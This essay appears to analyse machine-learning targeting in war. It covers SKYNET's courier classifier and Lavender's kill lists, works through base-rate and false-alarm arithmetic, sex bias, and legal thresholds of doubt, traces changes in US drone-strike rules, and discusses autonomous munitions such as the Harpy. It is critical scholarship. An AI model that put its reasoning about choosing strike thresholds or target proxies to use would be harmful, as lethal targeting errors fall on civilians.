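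The analysts had only seven known couriers to test the program on. They left out one at a time, trained the program on the other six and a large random sample of Pakistani phones, and checked whether it could find the one they had left out. They assumed none of the 100,000 random phones belonged to a courier. Their first method compared each phone with the average courier, and at best it wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary phones while missing half the couriers. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, cut the false-alarm rate to 0.18% at the same miss rate. With more training examples, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

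Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that an error rate of 0.18% across 55 million phones would wrongly flag about 99,000 of them. A rate of 0.008% would wrongly flag 4,400. Nobody has published the number of couriers in Pakistan, but if there were 1,000 and the program found half of them, 0.5% of the phones flagged at the higher rate would belong to couriers, and 10% at the lower rate.

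The rates are also uncertain. If the program found four of the seven couriers, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 18% to 90%. The false-alarm rate depends on the same seven phones, because the analysts measured it at the cutoff score that flagged half of them. If one courier had travelled a little less, that cutoff might have been quite different.

The extra training examples were also chosen partly for their travel patterns, which the program used to judge people. Analysts had searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the phones with "interesting" travel patterns. This may have made the program better at finding frequent travellers without making it better at finding couriers. With the extra examples, it did slightly worse on a separate measure, how near the top of its list the known couriers ranked.

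Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised the testing. In Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet*, he says that if the NSA trained and tested the program on the same records, its assessment was "ridiculously optimistic". The objection does not apply to the seven couriers, since the analysts did hold each of them back. It could apply to the ordinary phones, because it is unclear from the slides whether the same ones served for both training and testing. If they did, the program had already learned that those particular phones were innocent, and it would make more mistakes on new ones. Ball did not object to the algorithm itself, which he called a good one, according to SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*

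When the NSA ran the improved program on all 55 million identifiers, 21 of the 500 highest scorers were already under NSA surveillance, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. This is evidence that the scores carried some information. But being under surveillance shows only that the NSA suspected those 21 people, and the result doesn't show whether the other 479 phones belonged to fighters.

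The highest scorer who had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore was probably Ahmed Zaidan, whom the slide lists as working for Al Jazeera. A journalist who covers militants has to travel to meet them, so his phone can move much like a courier's.

In early 2016 a re-examination of the slides led to claims that SKYNET had caused mass killing, which Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* repeats in its title. The slides don't support these claims, since they describe preliminary results and don't mention strikes. Mic acknowledges that nobody outside knows what happened to the program's output. The numbers don't fit either, because Privacy International puts the number of people killed at 2,500 to 4,000, and a list of 99,000 phones is roughly 25 to 40 times as long. The NSA also had a reason to keep a courier alive, since he might lead it to the people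 he worked for. Somebody may have used a SKYNET score as one piece of evidence for a strike, but no public document shows it.

Even a version that made no errors would have identified couriers, and "courier" is not a legal category. Someone who carries orders for a particular ambush may be taking a direct part in hostilities, while someone who carries a commander's letters to his family is not, but their phones might move in the same way.

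### Lavender in Gaza

The evidence linking software to strikes is much more direct in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army was using a program called Lavender to mark suspected militants for assassination. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and been directly involved with such tools, according to Progressive Hub's reprint, *Israel is using AI to direct its bombing terror campaign*. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and marked as many as 37,000 people, according to Fortune's (2024) summary of the reporting.

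The sources said that early in the war, officers could adopt Lavender's list without examining the intelligence behind it. One described himself and his colleagues as a "rubber stamp". Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes him as saying they typically spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. At that speed, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

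Checking a target's sex could catch some mistakes, such as marking a woman because her husband, a suspect, had passed her his phone, but it would miss a male civilian whom Lavender had wrongly marked. If nearly everyone on the list was already a man, the check would barely change the share of fighters on it.

The army reportedly knew that about 10% of Lavender's results were wrong. According to Ynetnews, the intelligence unit got this figure by checking a random sample, and the army then approved extensive use. The officers probably meant that 90% of the people marked were militants, which is the quantity the formula gives. The 10% can't be the false-alarm rate, the share of civilians wrongly marked, because Gaza had roughly a million adults, and a tenth of the civilians among them would be more than twice the number Lavender marked.

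If so, and if the rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked by mistake. This would still be much better than the 31% in the example district. It would require a false-alarm rate of only about 0.4%, and Gaza's base rate was also higher.

But the 90% figure comes from the intelligence unit's check of its own program. If the unit's files were wrong about who belonged to Hamas, the check could have counted errors as correct answers. Fortune also reports that the training data included civil defence workers, who are ordinarily civilians. A program could match such labels perfectly and still mark people whom the law protects as fighters.

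The rate also depends on the score at which officers start treating someone as a target. Human Rights Watch (2024) writes that army officers reportedly set this threshold. One officer told reporters that commanders were "always pressuring us" for more targets, which gives officers a reason to lower it. Suppose a lower threshold in the example district raised detection from 90% to 95% and false alarms from 1% to 3%. The program would find 25 more fighters and flag 1,990 more civilians, and the share of fighters among those flagged would fall from 31% to 14%. A sample checked at the old threshold would not show these changes.

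*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, finds no sign that the army corrected the errors while it was using the system. It also says that outsiders cannot verify the reporting without full access to the army's systems.

Human Rights Watch inferred how Lavender probably works from a February 2023 presentation by the head of artificial intelligence at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division. He described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that the army first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which a program starts with people the army already suspects, identifies traits they share and looks for those traits in everyone else. Nobody has confirmed that the others are civilians, so developers cannot simply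 count false alarms among them, a difficulty the NSA also had with its random phones.

The traits Lavender uses are not public. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, describes a similar "target machine" and mentions traits such as being in a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Being in such a group is a digital form of consorting with known militants, one of the signatures Heller rejects.

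Changing address may have been unusual in Gaza before the war, but on 13 October 2023 Israel ordered more than a million people to leave the north. If a sign that used to fit 1% of civilians in the example district came to fit 20% of them, the same software would flag 19,900 civilians, and the share of fighters among those flagged would drop from 31% to 2%. It is unknown whether Lavender relied on such signs or whether the army adjusted it after the evacuation order.

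### The army's denial and later evidence

The Israeli army immediately denied the story, saying it did not use artificial intelligence that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" (The Washington Times, 2024). In its reply to The Guardian, which Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes, the army called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack.

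A longer statement by the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) still took this position after an update on 19 October 2026. The IDF says that an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike. It also says that inclusion in Lavender can never be the only basis for treating someone as a target. The IDF argues that the tools make mistakes less likely by bringing relevant intelligence to the analyst's attention.

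The IDF's statement and the officers' accounts differ partly because the statement describes what procedures require, while the officers described what they did under pressure in the first weeks of the war. For example, an analyst who looks at a file for 20 seconds has still formally reviewed it. The IDF's denial that it tries to predict who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation, unless the presentation described a different tool from Lavender.

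Later evidence supports parts of the original report. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army has a tool with the function attributed to "Where's Daddy?", which alerts operators when a marked person's phone enters a place such as the family home. Tracking phones adds another source of error, because people lend, swap and lose them. If 90% of the people marked were militants and each phone was with its owner 90% of the time, a militant would be at the phone's location in only 81% of attacks. In many of the other cases, the person holding the phone might well be a relative.

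The Jerusalem Post later described a debate among senior Israeli officers about whether the software's recommendations had received enough scrutiny. That debate is consistent with the claim that officers rubber-stamped the recommendations, but does not prove it. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used these tools, or how much other intelligence it relied on, so the 10% error rate and the 20-second review time still rest on what anonymous officers told reporters.

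### How developers choose features to stand for legal facts

Both programs have a practical problem that Afina's doctoral thesis, *Combat Code Compliance* (2024), examines in detail. The legal test is whether someone belongs to an armed group or is taking part in hostilities, but no database records that. Developers therefore use measurable features that tend to accompany it. Al-Qaeda's couriers work in secret, so the NSA had almost no direct evidence of who they were and used phone locations and messaging logs instead. The program then identifies which combinations of these features are common among known cases and scores new people by how well they fit.

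Like Heyns and colleagues, Afina argues that using such proxies is not unlawful in itself. Soldiers rarely have direct evidence that someone belongs to a group without uniforms, and ignoring indirect evidence could make their decisions worse. Proxies can sometimes protect civilians. An enemy might alter the red cross on a hospital just enough to confuse an image-recognition program. A program that also used data on vehicles rushing in and out would be harder to fool, though heavy traffic can also indicate a military post.

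Afina is less convincing when she suggests that an assessment is likely to be more accurate if it includes more data points. More data help only if they add new information, as the example of the lorry driver shows. She recognises part of this problem when she warns that too much data can add noise.

In one of her examples, researchers profiled members of the Provisional Irish Republican Army using 39 variables, including age, location, role and employment. Such a profile can show the detection rate, which is the share of members who fit a description such as "unemployed man in his twenties", but not the false-alarm rate, which is the share of men who never joined but fit the same description. To find the false-alarm rate, a developer would have to study ordinary people in the same streets.

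Afina's warning about proxies comes from an attack that involved no machine learning. In 1991 the United States bombed the Al-Amiriyyah air-raid shelter in Baghdad, believing it was a military command centre. The supposed evidence included barbed wire, equipment protected against electromagnetic pulses, and intercepted military communications. But a sign at the entrance identified the building as a public shelter, and a nursery school and a supermarket were nearby. The barbed wire and the protected equipment were poor evidence even together, because a well-built public shelter could easily have both. Afina concludes that the attackers should have sought information from the ground as well as from the air.

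She also argues that the duty to take precautions extends to the people who build and test such software. Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and their decisions increasingly depend on choices developers made months or years earlier. On this view, a state should require its contractors to clean their data and test their proxies where feasible. The treaty does not mention developers, so this is an interpretation. It makes practical sense, though, because a commander with 20 seconds cannot discover that the training data counted civil defence workers as militants.

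### How bias about sex and age enters the score

AI is more likely to identify a middle-aged man walking down a road as a target than a woman on the same road, according to the University of Amsterdam's introduction to an interview with legal researcher Taylor Woodcock. She compares such software to a program that seemed very good at telling wolves from dogs in photographs but was actually detecting the snow behind the wolves. Targeting software can use a person's sex in the same way if most of the fighters in its training data are men.

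Bias can enter before training starts. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, trace it to unbalanced data and developers' assumptions. If a data set contains thousands of suspected militants, nearly all of them young men, but very few young men confirmed to be civilians, the program has few examples from which to learn that most young men are not militants. SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute where Bruun and Bo work, connects this bias to the older habit of treating men of a certain age in a certain place as lawful targets.

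Sex is evidence where nearly all fighters are men, but being male only doubles the odds that someone is a fighter. Civilian men also bear all the harm from false alarms. If all 995 false alarms in the example district are men, a civilian man has a 2% chance of being flagged and a woman has none, even though the overall rate is 1%.

Deleting sex and age from the data would not solve this, because men and women often differ in how they travel, work and use phones, and a program can use those differences instead. It would be better to measure the false-alarm rate separately for young men, older men and women.

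Human analysts have the same prejudices, but Woodcock worries that software reproduces them systematically and in a form that is hard to contest. A program applies the same mistake to everyone it scores, while a prejudiced analyst affects only the files he reviews. A consistent mistake is in principle easier to measure and correct than the varying mistakes of a hundred analysts, but only if the military looks for it. As Woodcock points out, the accuracy rates that militaries tend to rely on come from test environments, and conditions in the war may be quite different.

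In her doctoral thesis, *Human-machine (learning) interactions*, Woodcock (2026) describes a longer-term effect she calls "statistical normalisation". If officers use software every day to sort people into targets and civilians, the software's picture of a typical target may begin to change how they understand those legal categories. A young man who often moves house may come to seem like a fighter to officers who have seen the software list many such men as targets, although moving house is not part of the legal test.

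Woodcock also warns that errors by an opaque program could come to count as reasonable mistakes. Attacking the wrong person is not necessarily unlawful if the decision was reasonable on the information available, and a commander usually can't foresee a particular error by such a program. But the case for calling errors reasonable is much weaker for a whole list than for one mistake. A commander who knows that 10% of 37,000 names are wrong knows that the list includes about 3,700 civilians, even without knowing which people they are.

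## How much doubt the law allows before an attack

Under Article 50, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt". A soldier can apply that rule without putting a number on his doubt, but a program that scores people needs a cut-off, such as 90%, above which it marks someone as a target. The law does not set a cut-off, so somebody has to choose one. *Know Your Enemy* (Marchant, 2019), which compares American, British and German practice, works from the hypothesis that nobody can program a system to comply with the law until the standards for verifying targets become clearer.

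Schmitt and Schauss (2019) explain in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that the delegates who negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s debated the presumption of civilian status but never settled how much doubt should trigger it. They rejected an Australian proposal to presume that a person was a civilian until his status was "otherwise established". They also rejected a Belgian and British proposal that would at least have specified what an attacker had to look for, by dropping the presumption once there were reasonable grounds for thinking the person was about to commit a hostile act.

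### National standards

States have since adopted their own wording, which Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, collects from their military manuals.

| Source | Standard | Figure it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Red Cross commentary on the Protocol | Even "slight doubt" obliges the attacker to seek more information | Close to 100% |
| United Kingdom | A person gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial" | None |
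| Norway | It must be more likely than not that the target is lawful | Above 50% |
| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" | None |
| United States | An honest, good-faith belief that does not rest on "mere speculation" | None |

Critics widely reject the Red Cross standard as unrealistic, because intelligence in war is rarely complete and insurgents hide among civilians.

Norway's standard is the only one in the table that a programmer could enter as a number. In the example district, a person matched by the single classifier would be 31% likely to be a fighter, which is too low to meet the standard, while two independent signs would raise the likelihood to 98%, which is enough. But the standard is lax when a force applies it to many people. If a force killed 1,000 people who were each just over 50% likely to be fighters, nearly 500 of them would be civilians. A list's average accuracy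 can also mislead, because a list that is right 90% of the time may include people who are only 40% likely to be fighters.

The amount of doubt the British standard allows depends on the situation. Under the UK manual, the rule on doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve the military situation. Schmitt and Schauss conclude that military factors partly determine whether a doubt is "substantial". The same evidence might therefore justify an attack by a patrol under fire but not by a drone crew that could wait.

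US rules of engagement in Afghanistan and Iraq also used "reasonable certainty", although Schmitt and Schauss regard that test as policy, not a legal requirement. The test did not prevent the mistakes in Uruzgan or Kabul.

The Pentagon's 2015 manual said that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists" in customary law, as the Lieber Institute's *A Commentary on the Amendments* recounts. The 2023 revision requires commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, and to judge that information in good faith. In the Lieber Institute's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, a lawyer reports that every military practitioner they had spoken to disliked the change. Legal advisers would have to tell commanders to presume civilian status in case of doubt, which almost always exists, without being able to say how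 much certainty would overcome that presumption. A programmer writing the rule into software would face the same problem.

### A threshold that moves with the target's value

Schmitt and Schauss think the law tolerates more doubt when the target is more valuable, so it is a mistake to look for a single level of certainty. In their test, the value of an attack's desired effect times the chance of achieving it must be larger than the harm of hitting a civilian by mistake times the chance of doing so.

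The chance of achieving the effect depends on whether the attacker has identified the target correctly, whether the weapon kills him and whether his death has the desired result. The weapon is about as likely to kill a civilian as a fighter, so that factor cancels out. Let p be the chance that the person is a lawful target, A the expected advantage of killing him if he is one, and H the harm of killing him if he is a civilian. The condition then becomes

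p > H / (H + A)

If the benefit of killing a commander during a battle is four times the harm of killing a civilian by mistake, the attacker needs to be only 20% certain of the target's identity. If the benefit of killing a sentry is a quarter of that harm, he needs to be 80% certain. Schmitt and Schauss give no such numbers and warn against applying their formula mechanically, but they accept that a valuable enough target may justify an attack despite "a significant likelihood of misidentification".

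Schmitt and Schauss defend this by analogy with proportionality, where a large military advantage can justify some civilian deaths. The analogy is doubtful because proportionality concerns harm to bystanders and does not let anyone aim at a civilian. An attacker who fires at a man with a 20% chance of being a commander is probably aiming at a civilian. Schmitt and Schauss do set a minimum, since they agree that speculation is never enough, but they do not place it at 50% or any other figure.

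Melzer's guidance for the Red Cross also supports the claim that context matters. It takes into account the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation and the harm that a wrong decision would do to the attacker's forces or to civilians.

Adil Haque, whose work Schmitt and Schauss summarise, also lets the required certainty vary but sets a higher minimum. The evidence that someone is a lawful target must always clearly outweigh the evidence that he is not. Above that level, a reasonable belief might justify attacking an insurgent leader if waiting is not feasible, while attacking a member who does only minor paperwork might require near-certainty. Haque argues that killing an innocent person by mistake is morally worse than sparing a dangerous one. Schmitt and Schauss object that this relies on ideas from outside the law. But Haque's minimum fits Article 50 better, because a presumption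 of civilian status means little if an attacker may fire at someone who is probably a civilian.

Geoffrey Corn proposes increasingly strict standards of proof, borrowed from US constitutional law on searches. An attacker would need "reasonable suspicion" to strike enemy soldiers and their equipment, "probable cause" for objects that civilians normally use, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who take part in fighting. For unconventional targets away from active hostilities, Corn would require something like clear and convincing proof. A program applying these standards would first have to decide which category a person belongs to, which is often uncertain, so fixed standards may be harder to program than they look.

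If Schmitt and Schauss are right, a cut-off chosen in advance can become wrong while the software is running. Suppose a developer sets the required certainty at 20% for the commander, but by the afternoon the commander's group has a capable replacement ready. If the expected advantage of killing him falls to half the harm of a mistake, the required certainty rises to 67%. A program that assesses only the man on the screen would not detect the change, because nothing about him is different.

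Schmitt and Schauss also say that nobody can express the value of an attack's effect mathematically. Under their formula, however, choosing a cut-off implies such a value. A cut-off of 90% treats the harm of killing a civilian as nine times the benefit of killing the right person. A developer could set the cut-off high enough for the least valuable target on the list, but the weapon would then fail to attack many valuable ones, and commanders would probably press for a lower setting.

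With vehicles as with people, the likelihood that a match is correct also depends on the base rate, or how common real targets are among the objects observed. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, imagines a drone that recognises 99% of enemy armoured vehicles but mistakes 10% of school buses for them. On a road with 50 armoured vehicles and five buses, about 99% of its matches would be correct. In a town with five armoured vehicles and 50 buses, only about half would be correct.

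Trumbull suggests keeping the drone 500 feet away from schools, which makes a mistaken match less likely, and flying it at night, which mainly makes a mistake less deadly. A school bus hit at night would probably be empty, but it would still be a civilian object.

Sari also calls the search for a fixed threshold misconceived, but he describes a weapon that uses one. The Israeli Harpy looks for the emissions of air-defence radars, and its required level of certainty is set before launch. A fixed threshold is easier to defend for the Harpy because few civilian objects resemble its targets and the value of destroying a working enemy radar is fairly stable. When a program picks out people by their behaviour, many civilians resemble the targets and the value of each attack varies.

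### Near certainty about what?

In May 2013, President Obama announced stricter rules for drone strikes outside recognised war zones. Officials had to show that the target posed a "continuing imminent threat" to Americans and that capture was not feasible. They also needed near certainty that they had identified the target correctly and that no civilian would be hurt.

The last two conditions guard against different mistakes. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* explains that the target's status is a matter of distinction, while bystander deaths are a matter of proportionality. Proportionality forbids only excessive harm to bystanders, so requiring near certainty that no bystanders will be hurt is a policy stricter than the law. An attacker can also be right about the target and wrong about bystanders, as in the January 2015 strike that killed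 two hostages.

Later versions of the rules refer to certainty that the target is "present". If the target is a named commander, the main doubt may be whether he is in the house. In a signature strike, operators can already see the man on screen, so certainty that he is present does not establish that he is a fighter. Just Security treats the judgment that he is a fighter as a separate precondition.

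### The effect on civilian deaths in Pakistan

Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, tried to measure the policy's effect on civilian deaths from strikes in Pakistan. They took the midpoint between the lowest and highest death estimates in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's records and added up the deaths for each month. They then fitted one line to the months before the policy began and another to the months after, and measured the gap between the lines at the starting date. If nothing else changed abruptly at that date, the gap is the policy's effect.

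They date the policy's start to July 2011, almost two years before Obama's announcement. Officials who had applied the policy told them it was phased in before it became public, and a statistical test found a break in the trend of deaths around July 2011. The totals below come from their data, with the middle row calculated by subtraction.

| Period | Strikes | Civilian deaths | Deaths per strike |
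|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2011 | 263 | 607 | 2.3 |
| July 2011 to May 2013 | 106 | 83 | 0.8 |
| After the announcement | 61 | 7 | 0.1 |

These rows add up to 430 strikes. Brookings' *Biden can reduce civilian casualties during US drone strikes. Here's how* also gives that total, but the text of the study refers to 351.

Raman and colleagues estimate that the policy prevented about 12 civilian deaths a month, based on the 22 months on either side of July 2011. The estimate falls to between eight and ten when they use 48 months on either side. By their most cautious calculation, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 7% of the time for the shorter period and 14% for the longer one, so neither result meets the usual 5% standard. They also estimate that the policy saved 320 lives in total. To calculate this, they gave each later strike the death toll of a randomly chosen earlier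 strike under Obama, which assumes that nothing except the policy would have reduced the toll.

The starting date is a weak point. It was chosen partly because deaths fell then, so testing for a fall on that date makes a chance dip look more meaningful than it is. The policy was also not entirely new in 2011, because Obama had issued an early order on CIA strikes that lacked near certainty. The Datta Khel strike, which killed 38 civilians and tribal police by AP's count, came only four months before the chosen date. The method gives the most weight to months close to the cut-off, so this one strike may account for much of the gap.

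Deaths could also have fallen because drones and missiles improved, because militants changed their behaviour, or because the United States had already killed the most important targets and had fewer reasons to strike. Raman and colleagues reply that neither the number of strikes nor the number of combatants killed changed suddenly in July 2011. That counts against a sudden drop in activity as the cause, but gradual improvements could still explain part of the fall, especially as deaths per strike kept falling after 2013. The study found no significant break in the data for individual strikes, only in monthly totals. This weakens the case for the policy's effect, because the policy was meant to change how officials approved each strike. The Bureau's data also depend partly on news reports, which can undercount civilian deaths.

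The fall is too large to dismiss, and stricter rules probably contributed to it. But the study cannot isolate the effect of a higher threshold, because the policy also changed what counted as evidence. Raman and colleagues write that it moved officials away from signatures and towards positively identifying targets. It also added legal reviews and more careful estimates of harm to bystanders. Officials who were unsure could keep watching or look for another source. By contrast, raising the cut-off in a program would make it reject more people as targets without giving it new evidence about the rest.

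Stricter rules may also have military disadvantages. A policy analyst told the researchers that requiring near certainty led to "missed opportunities" to strike terrorists, though Brookings notes that this is hard to confirm.

### The rules from 2017 to 2026

Each change of president since Obama has brought a change in the rules.

| Rules | Certainty that the target is present | Certainty that no civilian will be hurt |
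|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | Near | Near |
| Trump, 2017 | Reasonable | Near, with exceptions |
| Biden, 2022 | Near | Near |
| Trump, 2025 | Reasonable (2017 rules restored) | Near, with exceptions (2017 rules restored) |

The first Trump administration began by narrowing where Obama's rules applied. In early 2017 it reportedly declared parts of three Yemeni provinces "areas of active hostilities", a term that the ACLU says has no legal foundation. The near-certainty rule did not cover such areas, so the administration could lift it there without rewriting the rule.

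New rules later that year also ended the requirement for senior officials from several agencies to vet each strike, according to Human Rights Watch (2017). Under the rules, which Middle East Eye quotes, proposals "need not distinguish" between important terrorists and other targets. This made it easier to attack low-level militants.

The written rules still required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Salon (2021), citing the New York Times, reports that a review under President Biden found officials had often made an exception. They kept that standard for women and children but accepted "reasonable certainty" for civilian men. This goes further than the old counting method, since officials accepted a greater risk of killing people they acknowledged were civilians, simply because they were men.

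Biden suspended these rules and in October 2022 approved a memorandum that again required near certainty on both points. It also required the president's permission for strikes on suspected militants outside war zones, according to Kokotakis (2023). Just Security notes that the memorandum did not cover Iraq, Syria or strikes in defence of US forces. The military justified the Kabul strike as self-defence, so a strike like it could have fallen outside the new rules too.

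President Trump rescinded the memorandum on 30 January 2025 and reinstated his first-term rules, which the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) describes as the framework for direct action since then. The White House reports no change in the criteria for who is a lawful target under the 2001 law that authorised force against al-Qaeda. The change was in how far policy restricts commanders beyond what the government believes the law requires. In February 2025 Hegseth signed a directive that eased limits on air strikes and raids and widened the range of people commanders could target, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*.

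The White House lists the strikes on alleged drug boats separately, under the president's own constitutional powers, and does not say what level of certainty they require.

Near certainty was never the rule on conventional battlefields. Modirzadeh (2025) describes a movement among American military lawyers to interpret the law so that it does not place what they consider undue limits on commanders in a large, fast and possibly existential war. A weapon designed for such a war would probably have to meet only the legal standard, which is looser than near certainty.

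The Pentagon has cut work that would help commanders reach near certainty. Its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, launched in 2022, called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the administration ended the programme in 2025. *Pentagon cut its civilian-harm unit* (Direct Message News, 2026) reports that staff fell from nearly 200 to about two dozen, apparently across the whole programme, whereas Turse's staff figures cover only one centre.

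Such cuts could also weaken the legal duty to verify targets, because the duty only requires what is "feasible", and that depends partly on the intelligence resources available. A military with fewer analysts might argue that it could not have checked more carefully. Kimberley Trapp, whom Sari cites, argues that states must develop the intelligence capabilities their resources allow. On that view, a rich state could not use its own staff cuts to excuse a poor check.

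In March 2026, Hegseth complained of "stupid rules of engagement". Human Rights Watch (2026) linked the remark to his weakening of the posts meant to ensure compliance with the laws of war. He cut the civilian-harm programme against the advice of senior officers, according to Rose and Allam (2026) in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*. They reported in August that the backlash might lead to a partial restoration. In September, the United States sent no delegation when an international group on protecting civilians, which it had helped to found, met at NATO headquarters, according to Allam and Rose (2026) in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*.

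## Checking each target when the criteria were fixed beforehand

A commander can choose sensible criteria and demand high certainty without checking anything about the particular truck that a weapon will hit. Under Article 57, whoever plans an attack or decides to launch it must verify "the objectives to be attacked" as far as feasible. A pilot who picks out a particular truck can check it before firing, but if he picks only a type of truck and a weapon finds one an hour later, it is much less clear who checks it, or when.

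Sari, who teaches international law at Exeter, approaches the problem by dividing target verification into four tasks:

- **Gathering information** about the possible target and its surroundings.
- **Assessing reliability**, or how far the attacker can trust that information.
- **Legal characterisation**, which means deciding whether the facts make the target a lawful one.
- **Individuation**, which means confirming that the person or object about to be hit is the one the attacker has characterised.

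The treaty mentions only the legal characterisation. Sari infers the first two tasks from the word "verify", since verifying a claim requires evidence and some assessment of its quality. He infers individuation from the phrase "the objectives to be attacked", which refers to particular people and things.

The duty to verify a target requires attackers to do everything feasible, so an attacker who does this and still hits the wrong truck has not breached it. The states that negotiated the Protocol rejected a draft that required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified a military objective, because they considered an absolute duty unrealistic.

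### Why approving a category does not verify a member of it

Mobile rocket launchers are military equipment, so a commander can easily approve them as a class of target. But the duty in Article 57 concerns the particular object on the screen, and as Sari points out, approving the class does not help anyone decide whether that object is a rocket launcher or a lorry.

Courts have also looked at particular targets. In the Strugar case, over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the defence could not rely on the mere possibility that enemy forces were inside the walls. The judges looked for credible intelligence about what the attackers had hit and found none. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, the appeal judges refused to accept that the character of a zone made attacks there lawful, and they examined who the victims were in each incident. The same reasoning counts against signatures such as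 "military-age males in an area of known terrorist activity", which depend heavily on the character of a zone.

NATO's procedure for planned attacks shows how the four tasks fit together. Staff compile a file on a proposed target and test the intelligence in it, and reviewers then formally consider whether the target is lawful. They may do this weeks before the attack, and what they approve is a description in a file. Just before firing, someone must still confirm that the object in the sights is a valid target and is the one described in the file. Norway's military manual requires soldiers to identify a person again if they lose sight of him. Sari concludes that attackers complete the duty only with this final confirmation. The US convoy rule of 2008 omitted much of that step, since operators did not have to confirm who was in a convoy that fitted the pattern.

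### The Harpy and the signal that defines its target

Sari's simpler example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it detects a radar to attack. The manufacturer's brochure, IAI's *HARPY* (2025), describes it as "fully autonomous". Before launch, the operator sets a search area and loads a library of signals from known air-defence radars. The Harpy compares each emission it picks up with the library and dives at the source if it finds a match. Nobody needs to know beforehand where the radar is, whereas a crew normally fires an ordinary anti-radar missile at a radar they have already found.

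Before launch, the operator characterises the targets legally by deciding that enemy air-defence radars are military objectives and how close a match has to be. The Harpy gathers some of the information, tests the signal against the library and picks out the individual target. Sari considers the machine's share of the work modest because the signal is the feature that defines the class. The Harpy also strikes once it has confirmed a match, so it does not have to track a target while circumstances change.

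His account slightly oversimplifies the legal step, because an operator can only predict whether destroying a radar he has not yet found will offer the military advantage that Article 52 requires. That prediction is fairly reliable over territory the enemy firmly holds, but much less reliable where the front is moving and the operator's own troops may have captured the radar.

### A system modelled on the SPICE-250

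A radar crew can defeat a Harpy by switching off the radar, because the Harpy aborts its attack if the signal stops. IAI also makes a smaller version that has a camera and infrared seeker as well as a radar seeker, so it can strike targets that emit no radar signal. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises "automatic search and engagement of both stationary and moving targets of all types" and a "man in the loop" to avoid collateral damage. The IAI website lists both modes. The camera makes the weapon harder to escape, but matching a target to the criteria then depends on what the target looks like.

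Sari's second example goes further in this direction. He models it on the Israeli company Rafael's SPICE-250, a winged bomb with a 75-kilogram warhead and a range of about 100 kilometres. Before the strike, its software learns what a type of target looks like, and it then compares the camera image with what it has learned. According to the company announcement reproduced in *Rafael unveils new Artificial Intelligence and Deep-Learning technologies in SPICE-250* (Valpolini, 2019), in ordinary use the pilot chooses the type of target and allocates a target to each weapon, so a person has already selected the target.

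Sari imagines a system that does without this allocation. The operator sends it to look for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown. It finds vehicles, classifies them, ranks those that match and tracks the one it will attack. The real weapon may be close to this. In C4ISRNET's *Israel's Rafael integrates artificial intelligence into Spice bombs* (2019), Rafael manager Gideon Weiss was asked whether the bomb would choose a second target if it could not find the first. He replied that this was up to users to decide in their own rules. The company might add automatic selection if enough customers wanted it.

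As with the Harpy, the operator settles the legal category beforehand. But the software now identifies each target by learned features that only stand in for the legally relevant ones. A self-propelled gun and an excavator both have tracks and a long projecting part, and how well the software tells them apart depends on its training. Weiss said that recognition becomes more robust as the data become more representative of the target. Software trained on photographs of guns in the open may therefore be poorly prepared to recognize one under netting beside a barn, and software trained only on pictures of guns would be poorly prepared to tell an excavator from a gun.

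Sari notes two other differences. Time passes between detection and impact, so the software has to keep following the same vehicle and not switch to one nearby. The system might also adjust its own target profile, which Sari worries would change the operator's legal characterisation instead of applying it. Rafael's announcement describes learning before the strike, not in flight, so this second concern applies mainly to updates between missions.

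Those updates could still pass on errors. C4ISRNET reports that images recorded during past launches could be used to train later versions. If analysts label every vehicle the bomb hit as a gun because the software classified it as one, the next version will learn to repeat the last one's mistakes. Software trained on the US records of unidentified dead men would have the same problem.

### A weapon that searches for people

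Sari works through the four tasks only for vehicles and radars. With people, the difficulty begins with legal characterisation. An operator can decide beforehand that members of an armed group with a continuous combat function are lawful targets, but these members emit no signal that distinguishes them from everyone else.

| Task | Harpy | System modelled on the SPICE-250 | Weapon searching for fighters |
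|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Detects radar emissions | Takes images of vehicles | Takes images of people |
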